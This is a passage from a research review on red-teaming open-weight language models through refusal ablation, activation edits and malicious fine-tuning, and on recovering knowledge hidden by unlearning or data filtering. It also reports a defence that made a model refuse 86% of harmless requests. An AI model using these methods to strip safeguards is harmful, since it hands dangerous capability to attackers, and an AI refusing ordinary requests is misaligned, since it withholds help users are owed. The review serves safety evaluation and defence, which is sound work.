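The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones elsewhere in its activations. Ranking requests along a different direction, which takes the spread of the activations into account, was right 99.9% of the time. When Brugere and colleagues removed that direction, the model kept refusing, with a harm score of 0.04. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' evidence that a model's recognition of harm and its decision to refuse are partly separate, so an attacker can find and remove the harm signal without removing the refusal.

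It also helps explain an apparent conflict with Kuo and colleagues, who concluded that a strong safeguard keeps activations for harmful and harmless requests distinct. They plotted activations after refusal ablation and found that the two groups stayed further apart in models with TAR, the safeguard that resisted best. INSEP merges the groups, but only along the direction that the attacker would estimate, so a model can keep them distinct overall without giving the attacker a direction to subtract.

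INSEP had the lowest average harm of the seven defences, and the automated search gained almost nothing against it. Its harm score was also low when the attacker estimated the direction from prompts unrelated to INSEP's training data, at 0.03 compared with 0.49 for the undefended model.

Attackers did better against INSEP when they searched more token positions. The standard version protects only the last token of the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let attackers read the refusal direction from any of the last five tokens, the worst-case harm score on the small Llama model reached 0.33. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered that score to 0.13. The undefended model scored 0.80.

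Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues used this method on ordinary models, and it doesn't depend on the averages that INSEP disrupts. INSEP also gives little protection against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the small Llama model scored 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. This result is relevant to whether testing against one kind of attack can replace testing against the other.

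The evidence about refusal ablation is strong, but it supports far fewer conclusions about edits that exist only at run time and have no equivalent in the weights. Brugere and colleagues tested only prefilling and edits that an attacker can save into the weights. They mention a method that finds features related to refusal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts, and suppresses those features while the model runs. They did not test it because it does not produce a modified model that people can share. Kuo and colleagues also saved their edits into the weights, and Hossain and colleagues ran a single run-time attack with fixed settings.

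### Who decides whether the model complied

An attack's measured success rate depends on the method used to judge whether it worked, and different methods give different results. The simplest method counts phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Brugere and colleagues built a version that looks for 23 such phrases in the first 150 characters of an answer, and compared it with a language model that read the whole answer. They found the language model more accurate, and cited earlier research in which phrase counting overstated attack success.

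Phrase counting fails because an answer can be useless without containing a stock refusal. A model damaged by an edit may produce gibberish, repeat itself or ask what the user means, and phrase counting would score all of these as compliance. It can also score a response as a refusal when the model apologises and then answers.

A trained harm judge correctly rates gibberish as harmless, so it tends to exaggerate the success of a defence that has ruined the model. Phrase counting tends to exaggerate the success of an attack that breaks the model, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases.

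Even two versions of the same judge can lead to different conclusions. Hossain and colleagues scored their results with a general language model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric, and again with a smaller model trained to reproduce the rubric's scores. Under the malicious attacks, the undefended Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85 with the larger judge and 0.76 with the smaller one. With CRL, a defence that trains the model to group harmful requests together in its activations, the averages were 0.85 and 0.70, so CRL helped a little according to the smaller judge only.

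Hossain and colleagues' main finding holds when the judge changes, because the attacks raised harm scores by far more than the judges disagreed. A small advantage for one defence over another may disappear under a different judge. A release rule with a threshold of, say, 0.8 would also have to specify the judge, since the undefended Llama model would score above the threshold with one judge and below it with another.

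### Compliance without competence

A model that agrees to help may still help badly, so Hossain and colleagues limited how much accuracy a model could lose on MMLU-Pro. When they chose the most harmful settings without this limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. The damaged model had a high harm score but would have been a poor assistant with difficult projects.

The same problem can make weak models look well protected. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT, while the version with 8 billion averaged 0.84. The small model refused only slightly more often (12% of requests against 10%), but its answers were less specific and less convincing.

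StrongREJECT does not measure whether an answer would work. It scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, so wrong instructions can score well if they are detailed and confident. To find out whether an edit unlocks a dangerous skill, testers need tasks with answers they can check.

Several defences that appear to work have actually broken the model. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, LAT, which trains a model to withstand perturbations of its activations, lowered the harm score to 0.003 but made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests. AMRA, which disguises the activations linked to refusal, lowered a Gemma model's harm score to 0.007, but only 17% of that model's answers addressed the question.

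TAR has a milder form of the problem. The published TAR version of Llama 3 8B scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against roughly 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24%, but the rest of the loss was real. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models and found a smaller performance loss on ordinary instructions, so the damage seems to depend on how a developer applies the method.

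Brugere and colleagues responded by ranking defences on a combined score:

score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept, at most 1)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. MMLU is an older, easier version of MMLU-Pro. Because the formula multiplies its parts, a low harm score cannot make up for a useless model. INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.47 for the undefended models. ART scored 0.56 and AMRA scored 0.38, although AMRA's average harm was less than half of ART's. Newer models are not always harder to strip of their refusals. Among the undefended models, Qwen3 14B scored 0.34, while the older Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.47.

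A combined score suits a developer choosing a defence, but the 10% limit used by Hossain and colleagues is more informative for judging an attack. How informative it is depends on the test it is applied to. Attacks that lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10% usually did the same to scores for coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no relationship to MMLU-Pro scores. Whether an edited model stays within the limit therefore does not reliably show whether it has kept the biology skills that worried the evaluators.

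Harm scores rose further when Hossain and colleagues raised the limit on capability loss to 20%, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. An attacker who wants help in a single field may accept a large loss everywhere else, so testers have to measure the edited model's skill in the field they are worried about.

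## Whether a fine-tuning test already covers activation edits

If a developer already plans to fine-tune a model maliciously before release, that test can replace a test of activation edits in some evaluations but not others. The argument for replacing it is that fine-tuning is the more powerful attack, so it should achieve whatever an edit could. This argument is strongest when testers want to know the most harm an attacker could get out of a model, and weakest when they want to know how few resources an attacker needs.

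### Why fine-tuning might be enough

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The permanent form of refusal ablation changes the weights in only one narrow way, so fine-tuning could in principle produce the same model. Kuo and colleagues call fine-tuning "the most expressive class of attacks", but they still recommend testing both.

Refusal ablation gives an attacker fuller use of what a model already knows, but fine-tuning on the right data can also teach it new skills. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study of its gpt-oss models relied on this to estimate a worst case.

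Many of the measurements support the argument that a fine-tuning test already covers activation edits. A fine-tuning attack did the most damage on 14 of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, although they did not try refusal ablation. Brugere and colleagues compared fine-tuning with refusal ablation on seven defended versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, all seven had harm scores between 0.71 and 0.79. The most effective form of refusal ablation produced lower scores on all seven, from almost 0 to 0.70. But the undefended model scored higher under ablation (0.83) than under fine-tuning (0.73).

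*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also found fine-tuning harder to withstand than refusal ablation. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to train models for safety. Refusal ablation raised the harm scores of three retrained models by about 0.2 and slightly lowered the score of a fourth. Fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed the added safety, even when none of them was harmful.

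### How a cheaper edit can get through

Fine-tuning could in principle produce the ablated model, but an actual run may never reach it. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps along a gradient, and a defence such as SEAM can make those steps unproductive. Refusal ablation doesn't use gradient steps, and SEAM did little to stop it.

Conversely, a defence can work against ablation but not against fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kuo and colleagues' defence against ablation, ART, cut the success rate of ablation by 34 percentage points but did not change the success rate of fine-tuning.

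A release test that consists of one known attack also gives developers a reason to tune their defences to that attack, which can make the result misleading. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, the harm score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but a stronger version of the attack still produced scores of at least 0.82 on every defended model in the experiment. If protection against weak fine-tuning does not carry over to strong fine-tuning, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to activation edits, which involve no training.

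Brugere and colleagues found that the developers of earlier defences against refusal ablation had also tested narrowly, each against at most one form of the attack.

### Both attacks on the same models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared fine-tuning with refusal ablation on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes. The toolkit, from the research organisation FAR.AI, removes a model's safeguards and measures what changes. It combines two results:

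effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is this product after the safeguards are removed, minus its value before. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to weapons and hacking. For the second factor, Dombrowski and colleagues generated 1,111 openly dangerous requests in the same three fields and had a judge model decide whether each answer complied.

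They fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, in separate runs, on 50 or 1,000 conversations with only safe answers. They applied refusal ablation as a permanent weight edit. The table shows the biology results for the Llama models, where the fine-tuning attack used the 51 harmful examples. The last two columns give compliance multiplied by the altered model's accuracy.

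| Llama model | Complied, original | Complied, fine-tuned | Complied, ablated | Effective capability, fine-tuned | Effective capability, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3B | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8B | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405B | 3% | 80% | no result | 0.68 | no result |

Nine models across both families underwent both attacks, and ablation produced higher compliance with biology requests in all nine. The difference was small for the larger Qwen models, where both methods removed nearly all refusals. It was large for Llama 3.1 8B, where ablation reached 98% compliance and the most effective fine-tuning run, which oddly used the 1,000 safe conversations, reached 86%.

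A developer who ran only these fine-tuning tests would have underestimated how dangerous the Llama models could become. However, the fine-tuning was light, with no more than 24 steps on the harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack, and a similar search might have closed the gap. The result is evidence against treating just any fine-tuning run as sufficient, but a thorough one might be.

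Refusal ablation also damaged the models less than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the quality of the 8B model's answers to harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while ablation lowered it only to 92%. Fine-tuning lowered quality less in the largest models, by 13 points for the 70B model and 5 for the 405B.

Ablation did not always work. Dombrowski and colleagues found no suitable direction in the smallest Qwen model, and they could not make a good ablated version of Llama 405B, which fit on their hardware only in compressed form. Fine-tuning raised Llama 405B's compliance from 3% to 80%. A tester using only ablation would have had no result for this model, the most knowledgeable in the study.

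#### Results by model size

Larger models were more dangerous once their safeguards were removed, mainly because they contained more knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 57% for the 1B Llama model to 85% for the 405B. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size.

The trend is less regular than that suggests. With ablation, the gap was 0.73 for the 8B Llama model and 0.66 for the 70B, because the original 70B model already answered some dangerous requests. In the Qwen family, the two smallest unaltered models complied with about three quarters of the biology requests and the two largest with about a fifth, so much of the widening came from the larger models refusing more often. Since anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, the capability that remains after removal is a better guide to the danger than the gap.

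Neither attack changed accuracy much, which is unsurprising given how Dombrowski and colleagues measured it. They took whichever of the answers A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not lower the score. A capability evaluation of this kind doesn't require removing safeguards. Removing them becomes necessary when the model has to write out a plan or carry out a task, because a refusal then hides what the model can do.

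### Eleven attacks on 74 models

Che and colleagues ran the broadest study of how results under one attack relate to results under another. They wanted to measure the danger from people who can tamper with a model, and to find out whether tampering could reveal weaknesses to prompts that no one has yet discovered. They took the second idea from safety engineering, in which a building has to withstand several times its expected load.

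All 74 models were versions of Llama 3 8B. Sixty-five had undergone unlearning, which here meant further training meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Che and colleagues made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods and saving eight versions of the model from each training run. The other was a published TAR model. The remaining nine were existing models: eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one "uncensored" model trained to comply.

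Five of the eleven attacks used only text. Two of these, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients to search for effective strings. BEAST searches for strings to which the model assigns high probability, and a version of PAIR uses a second language model to write and improve the text. The fifth was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

The six tampering attacks were:

- optimised perturbations of the embeddings
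- optimised perturbations of the activations at the fifth layer
- pruning, which deleted the 15% of weights that seemed least important
- fine-tuning on harmless text
- malicious fine-tuning of a small add-on to the weights (LoRA)
- malicious fine-tuning of all the weights

Only the first two are activation edits, and neither is refusal ablation.

#### What the attacks recovered

To compare the unlearning methods, Che and colleagues used a score that rewards lost biology knowledge and penalises other damage:

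unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means the model can only guess about hazardous biology but keeps its other abilities. The original model scores 0. The table gives the accuracy of each method's best version on the WMDP biology questions. Guessing would get about 25%.

| Method | What the training does | Unlearning score | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
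|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Redirects activations on hazardous text | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | Imitates someone ignorant of the subject | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | Removes directions that hazardous text relies on | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | Pushes those activations towards random noise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
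| RMU+LAT | Adds practice against perturbed activations to RMU | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | Raises errors on hazardous text only | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | Practises against simulated fine-tuning | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| None | Original model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |

Text attacks recovered little of the lost accuracy, whereas tampering restored most of it in every model except TAR's. TAR had the lowest unlearning score of the eight methods, mainly because the training left the model barely fluent, so its resistance to tampering is not impressive.

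Malicious fine-tuning was especially effective, which supports the substitution argument. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One step on harmless text can hardly teach a model hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning took less compute than activation edits in this study. Each perturbation took 600 forward passes (running the model) and 600 backward passes (computing gradients). Che and colleagues count at most 16 of each for fine-tuning, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. The passes varied in size, so the comparison is rough. But it shows that the argument that activation edits need little compute applies mainly to refusal ablation by averaging, and much less to edits that attackers must find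 by optimisation.

#### How well one attack predicts another

Che and colleagues measured how much each of eleven attacks raised biology accuracy in each of the 65 unlearned models. Three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in these increases. This suggests that the attacks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a few well-chosen attacks could stand in for many.

A model's result under malicious fine-tuning is a poor predictor of its results under other attacks, including activation edits, even if fine-tuning usually does more damage. The largest component separated the two malicious fine-tuning attacks from all the others. Text attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the success of one attack rose and fell in exact proportion to the other's. Tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly with one another and with text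 attacks. The two malicious fine-tuning attacks resembled each other less than the activation edits resembled the text attacks.

Activation edits, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text predicted text attacks better than malicious fine-tuning did. Malicious fine-tuning was still useful, because on 64 of the 65 models the more successful of its two forms did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks.

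Che and colleagues then tried a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team. Malicious fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations weakened, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted the attack's success well. Tampering results on WMDP also poorly predicted results on the institute's own biology test. An evaluator who cares about a particular dangerous task therefore has to measure performance on that task after tampering.

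Results were similar but weaker for the nine refusal models. Malicious fine-tuning beat the five text attacks on all of them except the uncensored one, but nine models were too few to show a clear correlation between tampering and text attacks. Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its prompts over several conversation turns, generally did better than the tampering attacks, although its success correlated with theirs.

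#### What this implies about unforeseen attacks

Che and colleagues infer that tampering tests can help evaluators anticipate text attacks that have not yet been invented. They used the five known text attacks as stand-ins for future ones. When they used four attacks to predict the highest success rate of any text attack, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between prediction and result from 0.77 to 0.83. Allowing them did not consistently improve predictions of the average success rate.

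The stand-ins were all quite similar, as their high correlations show, and a new attack may not resemble them. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it probably made their experiment understate the value of tampering tests. The similarity also makes the 64 out of 65 less reassuring, since a less familiar attack had already reduced the figure to 60.

Most of the 65 models are successive versions from eight training runs, and all began as the same Llama model, so they are not 65 independent trials. The figure of 64 comes from comparing fine-tuning with text attacks, so it does not show whether fine-tuning would beat refusal ablation.

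### In what sense the estimate is conservative

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI goes further and treats the result of a tampering test as an upper bound on risk, but a finite set of attacks cannot establish one. If A is the set of attacks the testers tried and s(a) is the harm that attack a achieved, then

highest s(a) among the attacks in A ≤ highest s(a) among all possible attacks

Tampering and prompting tests both give a lower bound on the worst case, and the tampering bound is usually higher.

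Che and colleagues make the narrower claim that malicious fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of how well text attacks will work. This was true of most of their models, and it could be useful to a company that hosts a model and lets customers send only text. The company's testers have more access than its customers, which gives the estimate a margin of safety. That margin isn't guaranteed, though. In the original Llama model, the best text attack reached 75% on the biology questions, while the best tampering attack reached 71%.

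Once the weights are released, attackers can do everything the testers did, and can keep trying for years after the test ends. A conservative test of an open-weight model would require the testers to have some other advantage over the attackers they have in mind, such as more money, better training data or more skill. A university lab with one server and a public dataset has none of these advantages over a professional team.

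The tools that testers use may also make the estimate too low. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of their own work, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note that the toolkit covers only two ways of removing safeguards and that its small datasets may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities. The estimate can also be too high. Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that a model is as competent on dangerous requests as on harmless exam questions, so the product overstates the danger if the model is less competent on dangerous requests.

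### The highest score and the cheapest success

An invented example shows when leaving out the activation edit matters. Suppose testers consider a model dangerous if it scores 60 or more on some harmful task, and they try three attacks.

| Attack (invented figures) | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | $20 | 62 |
| Light fine-tuning | $300 | 63 |
| Extensive fine-tuning | $50,000 | 70 |

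The highest score is 70, and the cheapest way to cross the threshold costs $20. If the testers leave out the activation edit, the highest score stays the same, but crossing the threshold appears to cost $300, 15 times the true cost.

The mistake can grow once the developer adds a defence. Suppose a new safeguard raises the cost of light fine-tuning from $300 to $30,000 but doesn't affect the activation edit. A test that used only fine-tuning would show the cost of an attack rising a hundredfold, even though an attacker could still use the edit for $20.

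Fine-tuning can therefore substitute for activation edits in a capability evaluation that measures only the highest score, provided that it has removed the refusals, which testers have to check. In the comparison by Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B still failed to comply with 27% of the biology requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples. If refusals remain, testers can apply refusal ablation to the fine-tuned model, which removes refusals more thoroughly than fine-tuning alone and keeps any skill the training added.

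The argument also fails if the capability evaluation assumes the attacker has a limited budget. An attacker with $100 can't afford either kind of fine-tuning in the example, so the edit determines the highest score that attacker can reach. A developer who wants to know what ordinary users or a single hobbyist could do with a model has to include the edit in the evaluation.

A safeguard evaluation has to include refusal ablation by averaging, because it is the known way past the protections that takes the fewest resources. Including it adds little work, since it requires no training and a developer equipped to fine-tune a model already has everything needed to run it.

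## Unlearning and filtered training data under tampering

An edit that stops a model from refusing gives an attacker access to the model's dangerous knowledge. Some developers try to remove that knowledge instead of relying on refusals. If they succeed, an edit cannot expose it, so testing such a model with activation edits mainly checks whether the knowledge is gone.

Developers can remove knowledge from a trained model by unlearning, or filter the relevant text out of the training data beforehand. Ideally, an unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one retrained without that text. Developers try unlearning because retraining a large model is expensive.

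### Recovering knowledge that seemed unlearned

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposed a strict standard under which unlearning fails if anyone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training only on data with little connection to the removed subject. These conditions keep the attacker from teaching the model the answers.

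They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. One had undergone RMU, which Che and colleagues also tested, and another had undergone NPO, which makes hazardous answers less likely. For comparison, they trained the third to prefer refusals using DPO, a common safety-training method. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%. As in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, a refusal could not lower the score.

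| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from earlier layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from outside the hazardous material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The activation edit resembles refusal ablation, but it removes a different direction at each layer. Łucki and colleagues found these directions by comparing the average activations of the original and unlearned models. They also developed a version that doesn't need the original model.

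The edit recovered all the accuracy lost to RMU, while reading the earlier layers recovered almost none of it. A tester who only read the activations would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The NPO result is harder to interpret. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so the edited NPO model's 45.1% could reflect recovered skill at multiple-choice tests as much as recovered biology knowledge. RMU's 64.7% is too high to be explained by test-taking skill alone.

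Editing activations can also reverse unlearning across languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about invented authors, made them unlearn some of the facts, and measured how the unlearning shifted the models' activations. Steering along a single direction at inference time recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. Their main unlearning method trained the models to say they didn't know, which is close to refusal training, so it is not surprising that the facts were still in the models.

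### When recovery is misleading

An edit can raise a model's score by supplying the answers. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran an original model and its unlearned version on the same question, and replaced the unlearned model's activations at one layer with the original's. Doing this at layer 6 of the RMU version of Zephyr restored the original accuracy, even though two of the layers that RMU had altered still ran afterwards. They point out that this does not prove the unlearned model kept the knowledge, because the original model's activations may have supplied it. In a separate test, a direction computed from the unlearned model alone closed part of the gap between the two models, which suggests some of the knowledge survived.

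This objection is weaker against Łucki and colleagues. Their edit removes the same few dozen directions for every question, and those directions can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. The replaced activations, by contrast, differ for each question and may already encode the answer.

The objection also affects how testers should judge the risk of a release. An attacker who has the original weights has no reason to attack the unlearned model, because they can use the original. If the developer has never published the original, a test that uses the original's activations assumes access that attackers don't have.

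Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for hidden knowledge without attacking the model. They compared a model's activations on questions that named a subject with its activations on versions that left the name out. The differences tended to point in the same direction when the model had knowledge of the subject, and scattered when it had none. This measure separated Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models they tested.

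The measure was less reliable after unlearning. Greater scatter was associated with less recovery when the attack put examples in the prompt, but the correlation was only −0.51, and its direction depended on the type of attack. The measure might help testers choose which models to examine, but it can't replace running the attacks.

Peleg and colleagues note that testers have no "true oracle" for what a model knows. The closest thing would be a model trained from scratch on data that leaves out the subject, which they considered too expensive to make. O'Brien and colleagues had trained models of roughly this kind.

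### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the set used in the final phase. The weaker version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only those classified as hazardous, about 5%. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used for training.

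Because WMDP rewards guessing, O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions of its biology test. In one, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models performed at about chance on this second version.

#### The attacks

O'Brien and colleagues tested activation edits. They optimised perturbations at five depths in the network, using 32 practice questions, and applied the same perturbations to every test question. The edits were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but failed when the model had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the edits made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general, in which case the higher score was not a sign of hidden knowledge.

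They also fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added only after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that redirects a trained model's activations on hazardous subjects.

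Filtering the training data and circuit breaking protected better against activation edits together than either did alone. Each made up for a weakness in the other, since circuit breaking did better on the multiple-choice test and filtering did better when the model judged each answer separately.

#### Effects on other abilities

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge outside biology, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss. Their models were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size and were not trained as chatbots or agents, so the result does not show how much ability a leading model would lose from filtering.

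### How long filtering lasts

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full run of the attack in Deep Ignorance, which takes ten thousand steps of fine-tuning, would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is a small obstacle and suggest that good training data may be a larger one. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. An attacker who already has such material would need to spend little more.

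Other experiments make filtering look much less durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed to train on only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 3,000 times as many tokens.

The difference probably comes largely from how the two groups measured recovery, though the models and subjects also differed. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, well before it has learned enough facts to answer difficult questions.

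Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression, adjusting the model once every 50 training steps to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the fine-tuning needed from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, still only about 0.01% of the model's training tokens. Activation edits would be an important test of this method, because suppression may partly hide medical knowledge that the model picked up from the remaining text.

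#### Larger models

Filtering seems to have a larger effect as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the difference in compute was only about 30 times.

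Removing tokens also gave better protection against fine-tuning. Undoing it in the largest model took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The large advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering may therefore depend on the subject and on how recovery is measured.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, filtering viral proteins out of the training data hurt their performance on viruses more. Undoing the filter also became more expensive, but cost no more than about $80 for the largest model. They cite work that found the effect of filtering also grew with size in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

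These models are all smaller than those in Deep Ignorance and far smaller than the leading open-weight models. Larger models may also learn more from the hazardous text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

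O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the same tool without the model, so some of this is less worrying than it sounds. But a model might still help by combining many sources, explaining them or spotting mistakes. Casper and colleagues expect a model that knows a field to search it better than one that doesn't, just as human experts search better than novices, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

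An evaluation of a filtered model therefore has to give the model documents and search tools. If the model refuses to use them, testers should remove the refusals first, because filtering does not protect against an attacker who edits away the refusals and supplies the missing facts.

### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI found much less benefit from filtering in gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused the filters for hazardous content built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a private model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they trained both not to refuse, the models performed about equally well on biology.

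The most obvious difference from Deep Ignorance is that more text on the subject remained. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model that sees half of those documents can still learn most of the facts. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject, even though this meant losing many harmless documents.

The comparisons also differed. O'Brien and colleagues trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues also tested skills such as finding errors in laboratory procedures, where a model that reasons well may make up for some missing facts. Their result is good evidence that halving the biology data gave little protection, but it provides little evidence about how well thorough filtering works.

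How well filtering works also depends on what it removes. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It has worked poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without specialised knowledge. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

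### What an activation-edit test can show

If an edit recovers the missing knowledge, the model still had it, provided the edit did not supply the answers or just make the model better at taking tests. Fine-tuning on hazardous text is a less clear test, since the model may be learning the subject from scratch.

Testers can check for false recoveries by applying the same kind of edit to a model that never learned the subject. If its score also rises, as happened on the multiple-choice test in Deep Ignorance, the increase does not come from hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered models, which other researchers can use for this comparison.

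A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Earlier researchers had reported that the text attack GCG did not work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to RMU and raised the model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. The knowledge was still in the model during the earlier tests, but the attack was too weak to recover it.

A failed edit is stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge if the edit usually succeeds on models that hide it. Suppose testers think the knowledge is equally likely to be hidden or absent, and their edit would uncover hidden knowledge 80% of the time. If the edit fails, the probability that the knowledge is hidden falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the edit would succeed only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%. Testers can roughly estimate an edit's success rate by trying it on models known to hide knowledge,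 such as the RMU version of Zephyr.

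## What developers test before releasing weights

Few developers report testing an open-weight model against tampering before they publish it. In the RAND Corporation's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 model families released from January 2025 to April 2026. They argue that most evaluation practices suit models that stay on a company's servers and overlook risks specific to published weights. They proposed approaches proportional to those risks. Only one family fulfilled all the approaches labeled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them.

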